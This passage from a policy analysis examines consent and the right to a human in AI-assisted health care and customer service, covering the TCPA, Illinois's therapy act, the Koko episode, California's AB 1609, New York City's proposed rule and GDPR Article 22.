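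Specific consent, an explicit yes to AI for a particular task, leaves the least doubt. People can still click "I agree" out of habit, or because the service offers no other button. Consent can also go out of date. In Utah's Doctronic pilot, a patient might agree to have an AI renew her prescription while physicians are still approving every renewal, then return for a second renewal after physicians have begun checking only a sample. Her original consent doesn't cover the second renewal if she agreed to one that a doctor would approve, but it does if she agreed simply to "renewal by an AI", though she may never have imagined that a doctor might not check it.

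Asking people to consent again after every software update would teach them to click through without reading. A reasonable compromise is to apply the legal test of materiality, so the company asks again when a change might have altered a sensible patient's answer. It would ask again if it removed the physician, gave the AI a new task or found that the AI had become less accurate, but not after an update that left the AI's measured performance unchanged.

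### The American rule on artificial voices

Few laws require someone's consent before an AI deals with them. The best known, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, restricts calls made with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has expressly agreed beforehand. The FCC (2024), the American communications regulator, ruled that this covers AI systems that generate human voices, with no exception for those that supposedly match a live agent. The usual exemptions, such as emergencies, still apply, and telemarketers need written consent. As Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out, the ruling does not ban AI or require consent for using AI to write text, so a human caller may presumably read out an AI's script.

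Because the ruling put AI voices in the same category as recorded ones, someone who agreed years ago to recorded appointment reminders may also have agreed to a conversation with an AI. In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers should mention AI when they ask for consent and again at the start of each AI call. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the FCC also asked whether people should consent separately to AI calls, and whether consent that companies already held should carry over, permanently or for a limited time. It worried that separate consents might confuse people who then received AI calls they thought they had refused.

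In its *APA Comments*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argued for explicit consent to interactive AI calls and to calls that clone a particular person's voice. It regarded a message giving the time of an appointment as much less risky. That is a sensible distinction, because an interactive AI can draw information out of the listener and adapt its pitch to her answers, which a recording cannot do. If she agreed to recorded calls in the past, she did not agree to calls that can do these things.

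The consent requirement still applies, but its legal basis is less secure than it was in 2024. The US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the act, so a judge could decide that an AI voice is not "artificial". That seems unlikely, given the word's ordinary meaning.

Withdrawing consent is also becoming harder. Callers have had to honour requests to stop made in any reasonable way. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, describes new rules, due to take effect on 25 November 2026, that let callers accept such requests only through one method they name, such as a website. The caller may then be free to ignore a patient who tells the AI voice "please stop calling me". Even a valid request in reply to one kind of informational call need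 not stop the other kinds.

Political callers may become exempt from the consent rule. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, has asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that the group's president told the Associated Press that political speech deserves the treatment that calls about deliveries, bank accounts and doctors' appointments already get. The request was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

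The act covers only calls that an organisation makes, so it does not help a person who rings an organisation and reaches an AI. It protects people from unwanted interruptions, whereas someone who rings a clinic about a headache wants to talk. But she has at least as much reason as someone who receives a call to care whether she is talking to a human or an AI.

### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

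The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines consent much more strictly. It requires an explicit written agreement that is informed, voluntary and specific, and that the client can withdraw. Consent does not count if the client only accepted broad terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters, closed a banner, or was deceived into agreeing. Consent that met this definition would come close to what Faden and Beauchamp call autonomous authorisation.

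The definition applies in only a narrow set of cases. If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help with tasks such as notes, she must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose, and she must get the client's consent. *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, a summary by the law firm HeplerBroom, describes consent as a condition of using AI for administrative and supplementary tasks in general, but the act does not require it for scheduling or billing.

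AI may not do the most sensitive work even if the client consents. A therapist may not let an AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions, and companies may not offer the public therapy that isn't conducted by a licensed professional. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act took effect when the governor signed it on 1 August 2025.

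A client who understands the risks and wants an AI therapist therefore cannot lawfully get one from an Illinois practice. Since she would be consenting, the ban has to be justified by the need to protect people who may be too unwell to judge the system, or by doubt that anybody can yet tell them how good it is. Those are serious reasons, but they weaken as evidence about particular systems improves, and the act provides no way to approve a system that proves safe.

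Elsewhere, regulators tend to require notice in every case and consent in some. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta's *What does a physician or physician assistant need to tell patients* (2026) requires doctors to inform patients whenever they use AI, even to take notes, and to obtain "meaningful consent where appropriate". It leaves doctors to decide when consent is appropriate.

### AI as a tool like any other

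Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, held focus groups with 19 people who worked with medical AI, or represented patients, around the Texas Medical Center in Houston. One of them, a bioinformatician, asked whether a surgeon needs permission to use a particular type of suture, and whether he should use one he thinks is worse if the patient refuses. A doctor added that she could not switch some of the models off, so a patient who objected might not be able to get care from her at all.

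Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors do not usually discuss software that automatically reads heart tracings with patients, although it affects treatment.

The comparison with a suture works well for an AI that a surgeon consults. She decides how to use it, can often see whether it has worked, and answers for the result. The comparison works badly for an AI that questions the patient and replies to her, because she may confide in it. Even for physical materials, calling something a tool doesn't settle what surgeons must tell patients. Many women who received transvaginal mesh, an implant for pelvic conditions, later complained that their surgeons had not warned them of its risks. The mesh was certainly a tool, but a reasonable patient would have wanted to know its risks.

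*Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) found a similar division among 42 people in a British pilot survey. One respondent thought patients need not always know about AI if it is "merely a tool" and the professional is in charge. Some thought express consent was necessary only when an AI's recommendations take effect without human oversight, as happens in most automated services.

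### Whether routine use implies consent

Some writers argue that patients can give implied consent to AI, as they do for a blood draw. In their view, once AI is part of accepted practice, a patient who accepts ordinary care also accepts the AI, so doctors need to ask only when the AI decides independently or when they use it in an unusual way.

Donahue, in *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning*, objects that this assumes what it has to prove, because the fact that hospitals use these systems does not show that they should. He cites a study in which about 65 per cent of American hospitals used AI-assisted predictive models and fewer than half of those checked them for bias. He argues that patients cannot have implicitly agreed to a standard that may give them worse care.

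His point about circularity is stronger than his point about bias. A hospital with a biased model should fix it or stop using it, whether or not patients agree, and an individual patient is unlikely to be able to detect the bias. Donahue also cites a poll in which most American voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, but the poll doesn't show what they think of a hospital's predictions.

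A simpler problem is that an action expresses agreement to something only if the person knows it is about to happen. A patient who holds out an arm for an injection can see the needle, but a patient who thinks a nurse is writing to her doesn't know she is dealing with an AI. So even if every clinic used a safe and unbiased AI, that custom could not show that patients had agreed to it.

### Matching the request to the risk

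Sara Gerke proposes "proportionate transparency". In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), she argues that the more an AI influences treatment, the greater the doctor's duty to explain it. Mello and colleagues propose a framework based on how much harm a tool could do and whether patients could act on the information. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they warn that disclosing every tool is impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* adds other factors, including how urgent the decision is and whether it can be reversed.

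This approach handles ordinary cases well. If an AI decides the order in which radiologists look at scans, patients can do little with that information, so a general notice seems enough. If a doctor wants an AI to record an appointment, the patient can easily say no, so the doctor should ask. If an AI decides whether a caller's headache is an emergency, a mistake could do great harm, and a caller who knows about the AI could try another clinic. The clinic should at least tell callers about it before they describe their symptoms.

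If a clinic's duty to tell patients about an AI depends on what they can do in response, the clinic would reduce that duty by closing its telephone desk, because patients would have fewer options. Any such test should count the options that the clinic could reasonably have kept open. Patients who can't refuse an AI can still use that information, for example by checking the AI's advice with a pharmacist or choosing another clinic next year.

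Asking for consent is also a problem when patients cannot refuse. One of Smith and Ives's respondents asked what happens to patients who say no: "No treatment?" The same person suspected that consent might be a way of "passing the buck" to patients for something they had little chance of understanding. In Houston, some participants favoured telling patients about AI without offering an opt-out. When patients have no choice, telling them is better than asking for their consent, because a signature would suggest that they had accepted a risk they had no power to refuse.

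### Deception that does no injury

The philosopher Tom Dougherty defends a stricter view in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013). He argues that lying about one's job or background to get someone into bed is a serious wrong, not the minor one many people think it is, whenever the lie conceals a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have led the other person to refuse. His main premise is that people waive only the rights they intend to waive. Suppose a woman would never sleep with a soldier, and a soldier tells her that he is a teacher. She does not intend to permit sex with a soldier, so she has not validly consented, even if she never finds out and nothing bad follows.

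If a clinic passes its AI off as a nurse to a patient who would have refused an AI, then on Dougherty's view it does not have her consent, though she may have no claim for damages because the advice was sound. If she distrusts AI only because of a film, her objection might not be material under the legal test, but on Dougherty's view it counts like any other.

The argument shows that consent has failed, but not how bad it is to proceed without it. Sex without valid consent is a grave wrong because people have strong rights over their bodies, whereas a shop whose chatbot pretends to be human wrongs its customers mainly by lying to them. A health line that does the same also collects intimate details from its callers.

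Critics can also attack the premise that private intentions determine what people permit. On that premise, a patient who would refuse any system built by a particular company has not validly agreed to a clearly labelled chatbot from that company, even if nobody lied and the clinic could not have guessed her objection. Dougherty's later book, *The Scope of Consent* (2021), avoids this result by tying what someone permits to the evidence about how to interpret her consent. The clinic would then be bound by what the patient said and by what it had reason to know about her. If she had written that she wanted to talk to a nurse, it could not treat her continued messages as agreement to an AI.

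### Koko's AI-written support messages

Koko is an online peer-support service where people describe a problem and strangers reply anonymously. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that it had provided support to about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. Volunteers could send replies drafted by the model, and the trial covered about 30,000 messages. Recipients rated the AI-assisted replies higher than replies written by people alone, and response times fell by half. Morris added that the replies stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped to write them, and that Koko had soon withdrawn the feature.

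Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived vulnerable people. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it while it was live. The replies carried a note that the sender had written them "in collaboration with Koko Bot". But only the volunteers chose whether to use the drafts. Recipients saw the note only after asking for support, and could do little except decline to read the reply. Some may also have misunderstood the note, because Koko used a bot to collect and deliver everyone's messages.

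People who ask strangers for support may care mainly that one of them took the trouble to answer, whereas a patient rarely cares who made the thread in her stitches. Someone who regards AI as a tool could defend Koko because a volunteer approved each reply, but a volunteer who sent a draft after only glancing at it had taken less trouble than the recipient probably supposed. Koko also could not argue that such use was routine, because ChatGPT was then only weeks old.

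A test based on the risk of injury would probably require only a notice, because a human checked the replies and recipients could ignore them. But it would not address the main complaint, which was about who had written the words. On Dougherty's view, Koko deceived nobody if recipients understood the note. If they didn't, it lacked valid consent from those who wanted only a person's words, and the high ratings don't make up for that, because people gave them while believing that a person had written to them.

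Koko could have resolved most of this by asking people before each request whether they would accept a reply that an AI had helped write. Those who said no could have waited longer for a reply written by a volunteer alone. Illinois's therapy act exempts peer support, which it defines as a service provided by "individuals with lived experience" of mental health conditions or recovery. A service whose volunteers mostly forwarded an AI's drafts might not fit that definition.

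### Asking properly in ninety seconds

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* sets out a consent script for appointments in which an AI assists a clinician. It is designed to take 60 to 90 seconds, which matters because doctors often object that they have no time to ask. After an opening sentence about the AI's role, the clinician spends about 30 seconds on a plain-language "AI Fact Label" covering what the system is for, its main limitations and any groups of patients for whom it may work less well. A patient who wants more detail can follow a link. The clinician then asks the patient to explain in her own words what the AI adds and what its limitations are, and offers a review by a human alone, with no penalty for choosing it. The patient's record shows what she decided and which version of the model she agreed to.

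The script addresses several objections to consent forms. Asking the patient to explain shows whether she has understood, which a signature cannot do, and recording the version lets a clinic find everyone who agreed before a major change. But for 20 patients a day, it would take up to half an hour of the clinician's time. That is reasonable for an AI that influences a cancer diagnosis but excessive for one that sorts appointment requests. Nobody has yet reported how patients respond to the script.

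An automated service could not use the script unchanged. It opens with a promise that an AI will assist the clinician and that a human remains responsible. If no clinician reads the conversation, the first claim is false and the second is misleading. The AI would also have to judge whether the patient had understood the AI's limitations. Clinic staff could read a sample of those exchanges, or ask some patients afterwards what they thought they had agreed to.

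The proposal also sets targets for clinics, including a median trust rating of at least four out of five. That target is a mistake because an accurate description of a poor system ought to produce low trust, and a clinic that revised the script until ratings rose could end up persuading patients instead of informing them. Another target, that at least 80 per cent of patients should understand the AI's role and limits, avoids this problem because a clinic could meet it even if most of those patients then asked for a human.

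## The choice of a human instead

If a patient who asks for a human would get no answer or be sent back to the same AI, the clinic can learn very little from her agreement to use it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent is not freely given if a person cannot refuse it "without detriment". An organisation can offer a human alternative and still fail that test if the human is slow to respond, expensive or hard to find.

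### How a choice becomes empty

The simplest way to steer customers away from a human is to let them wait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a software vendor's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 per cent said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant at once. The survey's figures imply that about 23 per cent of all respondents would wait more than five minutes for a person, and 13 per cent more than ten. People may well be less patient on a real call. A company can therefore keep all its staff and still send most customers to its AI by letting the queue grow to ten minutes.

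Waits can be fair, because they mostly deter people who would gain little from a human. In the invented bank example, staff were 40 percentage points more likely than the AI to resolve an unusual request. A caller who would give an hour of her time to have such a request resolved should be willing to wait up to 24 minutes for staff, while a caller who has lost a card gains nothing by waiting. But whether people wait also depends on how much spare time they have, so a shop worker on a short lunch break will give up before a pensioner with a less serious problem.

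Charging extra for a human raises the question of whether people who choose the AI do so freely. Many airlines charge more for booking by phone than online, and few people would say that this forces anyone to book online. A fee is harder to defend when the service is essential, or when the fee is far higher than the cost of the staff, because it then works as a penalty for refusing the AI.

People often stay with whatever they get first. If a bank's phone line connects every caller to an AI and 90 per cent never ask for a person, the bank can't conclude that 90 per cent prefer the AI, since some may not have known they could ask. It would learn more about callers' preferences by offering both at the start and giving the current wait for each.

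It can also be hard to find a way to reach a person. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a blog article from Chatbots Behaving Badly, describes an anonymous New Yorker who spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's AI phone system just to leave a message about a prescription. The article partly blames a measure that the industry calls containment, which counts the conversations that never reach a paid employee, whether the customer got an answer or gave up.

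### California's AB 1609

California's AB 1609 will require large companies to make a person available to customers. It became law on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. They may not pass a chatbot off as human, and they must give Californian customers a simple way to request a person on every channel where they provide customer service.

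Once a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort to do one of the following:

- connect her to a person within 15 minutes
- give her a specific time, within one business day of the request, when a person will call or connect with her

After she reaches a person, the business must try not to keep her waiting for more than 15 minutes at a time, or more than an hour in total. Pharmacies may instead return her call within one business hour, which is close to what the New Yorker wanted. The 15-minute limit for reaching a person does not apply to emails, web forms or voicemail, and the duty applies only during regular customer service hours. A company that has no telephone service on 1 January 2027 does not have to start one, as long as customers can promptly reach a person another way.

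The act excludes services that have a free option. It also exempts telephone and water companies that comply with the state's service rules, credit reporting agencies, and lines meant only for employees or other businesses. Hospitals are exempt for almost everything connected with care, including appointments and billing. A business is also excused when an emergency or technical outage prevents it from complying.

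The woman with the severe headache would probably get nothing from this act, because a hospital would fall under the exemption and a small clinic's revenue would be far below the threshold. AB 3030 should give her a way to contact a human, but it doesn't limit how long the human may take to answer.

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but the act does not define a single violation. If every unanswered request counts, 1,000 of them could cost a company almost $10 million. If a month of understaffing counts as one violation, the first penalty is at most $5,000, which is 0.001 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. A business also satisfies the good-faith requirement by using commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve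 compliance, so a company that plans for enough staff but has too few on a busy day has probably not broken the law.

### How five minutes became fifteen

The bill began with stricter limits. In January, Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026) announced that customers would reach a person within five minutes. Lawmakers had loosened most of the main terms by September:

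| | Draft of March 2026 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Duty | To meet the limits | To make a good-faith effort to meet them |
| Complaints procedure | Required | Not required |

Customers also lost some control over how they reach a person. The April version let them choose whether to wait or book an appointment, and whether to communicate by phone, text or email, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also required the business to estimate the wait. The final text omits all of this, so a company could apparently book every customer an appointment for the next day, which would be little use to someone whose flight has just been cancelled.

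The Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored the bill, argued that chatbots often misunderstand complicated problems and send people in loops. A coalition of unions added that people's health may suffer if they can't reach a pharmacist. The sponsor also wanted to protect customer service jobs, which may help explain why the bill requires a person instead of a better chatbot, though the arguments about customers don't depend on that motive.

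In June, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) argued on behalf of a coalition of industry groups that rigid time limits would rush staff into mistakes and force companies to staff for peak demand all the time. It wanted businesses to be free to answer urgent calls before routine ones, and said that secure online channels often handle identity checks better than the telephone does. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) complained in *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) that the bill would cover services sold to other businesses. The final text exempts lines used only for those services.

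The Chamber also asked lawmakers to require access to a person only if the AI had failed to resolve the problem, but the lawmakers did not add that condition. It would have saved companies money on requests their AI could easily handle. But customers would have had to use the AI before they could refuse it, and the company would often have decided whether the AI had failed.

*California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected to the draft's five-minute limit because companies use chatbots largely to cope with surges in demand. It suggested judging companies by whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or an AI. That is a better test of quality than a time limit, but it doesn't help a customer who wants a person even though she believes the AI would probably solve her problem.

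The Foundation's point about enforcement is harder to answer. The draft did not require companies to record how long customers waited, so prosecutors would have had to rely on complaints. The final act requires no records either, and it no longer requires a complaints procedure.

The lawyer Alexei Klestoff, quoted in Davy's *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (2026), expects laws like these to reduce the savings from automation without ending it. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the handover to a person into their AI products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Zendesk therefore earns more when its AI solves problems, but also when the AI discourages customers from asking for a person.

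### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule. Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026) reports that it would apply to any company doing business in New York City, with fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* notes that the rule would cover phone menus as well as AI. The rule is not yet in force. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 17 November. Public comments close on 18 December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

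Chatbots Behaving Badly explains that, under New York's draft rule, the city would presume that a business with no route to a person was breaking the rule, though the business could try to prove otherwise. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*, summarises the rule more directly, as requiring businesses to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot cannot help. The route to a person would have to take a single step, such as pressing 0, and put the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer a substitute, such as a callback within a stated time, an email address, or just the hours when staff are on duty.

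New York's rule would therefore cover small businesses that California's leaves out, and customers would learn how long the wait is before deciding whether to ask for a human. But it sets no limit on the wait, and a business whose staff were busy could give customers an email address instead of a conversation.

New York's draft also partly addresses the Reason Foundation's complaint about records. It would require businesses to count each year how many automated conversations ended without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. If both figures are high, many of the conversations that seemed successful probably failed.

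### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law addresses the choice of a human through rules on automated decisions, not conversations. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation generally needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

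The customer therefore gets a person to review what the AI did, not to replace it. Most of what a service chatbot does is not a decision in this sense. If an AI at a European clinic refused the headache patient an appointment, she might be able to invoke Article 22. Her case would be much weaker if it only advised her to rest, although that advice could harm her just as much.

Article 22 requires more of the human than AB 1609 does. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So a bank cannot easily avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the score implies.

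AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service. That definition does not prevent the agent from reading out the AI's answers. The Chamber asked lawmakers whether the live representative must be able to resolve the problem, and the final text leaves this open.

### What people choose when both are available

The Assembly committee cites a white paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 88 per cent of respondents preferred talking to a person and only 35 per cent thought chatbots solved their problems effectively. The respondents were mostly comparing staff with the chatbots they had already used, so their answers don't show what they would choose if the AI were good.

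*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) gives better evidence, because some of the 70,000 job applicants in its experiment chose their own interviewer. A recruitment firm was hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and others to an AI that interviewed them by voice, while a third group could choose either. Human recruiters then judged the interviews in all three groups and decided whom to hire.

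Of the applicants who could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI interviewer. Those with lower standardised test scores were more likely to pick it. Random assignment to the AI raised the share of applicants who received a job offer from 8.7 to 9.7 per cent. It also increased the numbers who started work and who were still there after 30 days. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly. Professional recruiters had forecast that the AI would do worse.

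An applicant who insisted on a human therefore gave up, on average, about one percentage point in her chance of an offer, which she might reasonably accept. Among applicants whom the researchers assigned to the AI without a choice, about 5 per cent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to it, whereas 22 per cent of those given a choice chose a human. If the firm had offered only the AI and counted the people who walked out, it would have missed most of those who preferred a human.

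The experiment can't show that callers to a helpline would choose as the applicants did. Many applicants may have liked the AI because it was convenient or because they expected it to treat everyone alike, and they knew something about customer service technology from the jobs they wanted. They were also choosing only who would ask the questions, and a human still made the hiring decision.

Evidence from health care is thinner. In a 2018 pilot at Australian diabetes clinics, Keel and colleagues had an AI check photographs of 96 patients' retinas for damage, and 78 per cent said afterwards that they preferred this to manual screening. The patients got their results quickly, and were not choosing between the two beforehand. In contrast, the students Longoni studied were less willing to sign up for a computer's stress assessment than for a doctor's. A Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues, *Population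 Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), asked about 1,000 adults to choose between imaginary hospital offers. They cared most that a doctor kept final responsibility, ahead of getting an explanation of the AI's reasoning or having it tested for discrimination.

These results suggest that people will often accept an AI for a defined task when it is quick and a human remains responsible. If only a fifth of customers choose a human, a company can offer everyone the choice and keep much of what it saves by using AI. Offering the choice costs more as more people refuse the AI, so it will cost the most for companies whose AI is bad or whose customers wrongly believe that it is. A company whose customers are mistaken can publish its AI's results to try to correct that belief.

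### When the human is worse

Suppose a clinic's AI misses half as many brain bleeds as its nurses, and a patient still wants a nurse. In medicine, a capable adult can refuse the better treatment, so the clinic should give her the figures and then let her have the nurse. The risk is mostly hers, and she may want something from the conversation that the figures don't measure.

A hospital shouldn't keep a method it considers unsafe just to give patients a choice. If its nurses don't meet the standard it requires of every provider, it should retrain them or stop offering the service, and tell patients where else they can go.

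The human alternative may also get worse because most people have stopped using it. Nurses who take few calls get less practice, and if the AI keeps the easy calls, they spend their time on the hard ones. A clinic that promises a human alternative has to maintain it by giving its nurses some routine calls or regular training. Otherwise, patients who choose a human will get an out-of-practice nurse while the AI improves every year, and the clinic will be able to cite the difference in quality as a reason to stop offering the choice.

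### When there is no human

In some places, people cannot choose a human because none is available. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended that software could replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis, a disease common in many countries with few radiologists. Someone who objected to the software could decline the X-ray, but there might be no radiologist to read it instead.

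Patients can still consent when a clinic has no doctor, since a lack of options is not a threat. But the clinic should tell them that no doctor is available, rather than describe the arrangement as a choice between an AI and a doctor. It should also mention anything else they could do, such as travelling to a hospital or returning on the day a nurse visits.

Offering a choice of a human is harder when only one is available and many people want her. Suppose 90 patients a day come to a clinic whose only nurse can see 30, so 60 go home without care. The clinic then installs an AI that can see everyone else. If 22 per cent of patients refuse the AI, the same share that chose a human in the job experiment, the nurse sees those 20 and has time for ten difficult cases that the AI passes on. If half refuse it, 45 people want the nurse, but she can see only 30 of them. If she sees them before anyone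 else, she has no time for the difficult cases from the AI.

A right to refuse the AI therefore cannot be a right to see the nurse first. She should see the sickest patients first, including those who were happy with the AI, and less sick patients who refused it should wait their turn. The Chamber's argument about urgent calls is sound here, even if companies also use it to defend long queues.

A health authority that installs an AI because it can't recruit nurses may later stop trying to recruit them, and the shortage then results partly from its own decision. The clinic should record how many patients ask for a nurse, because patients who learn that there is none will eventually stop asking, and the authority could wrongly conclude that they are satisfied.

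### Whether there should be a right to a human decision

The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They gave three reasons: doctors help patients to form and act on their own values, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to society.

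Better technology could weaken the argument from bias and opacity more than any of the others. That argument also applies to doctors, whose reasoning patients understand less well than they think. The argument about values is stronger. A patient with cancer may care more about staying at home than about living a few months longer, and a doctor who knows her can help her see that. An AI can ask about her priorities, but she may not want to work them out with a machine.

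Making AI more accurate would not answer the argument about society. A patient might refuse an AI because she fears that doctors will lose their skills. Her refusal alone will hardly prevent that, so it is fair to ask why the hospital should pay for it. But hospitals already respect refusals that have nothing to do with medical results, such as Jehovah's Witnesses' refusals of blood transfusions.

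In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq was mainly concerned with governments that use machine learning to make decisions about bail, welfare and similar matters. He found that a general right to a human decision could not be justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, by the need for the state to reason about individuals, or by harm to others. He instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court.

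Huq's case is strong for decisions that don't need the consent of the person they affect. A judge doesn't ask a defendant to agree to a bail decision, and if defendants could choose between a judge and an algorithm, many would pick whichever they expected to be more lenient. Something similar may have happened in the job experiment, where applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. When a decision awards jobs or imposes a penalty, letting each person choose the decision-maker can be unfair to everyone else.

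A patient who wants advice is in a different position, because nobody may treat her without her agreement. Her right to refuse the AI doesn't depend on the nurse being more accurate, so Huq's objections don't defeat it. But that right doesn't give her a right to a nurse. A customer who dislikes a shoe shop's chatbot can buy her shoes elsewhere, and the shop doesn't wrong her by having no staff to talk to.

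The organisation has to provide a human when it already owes the customer the service, or when she can't reasonably go elsewhere. A public clinic owes its patients care, and a bank that holds a customer's savings can't tell her to find another bank when she asks about a missing payment. On this view, the Chamber had a reasonable argument when it asked lawmakers to leave prospective customers out of AB 1609, because they can usually go to another company. The final act still covers them.
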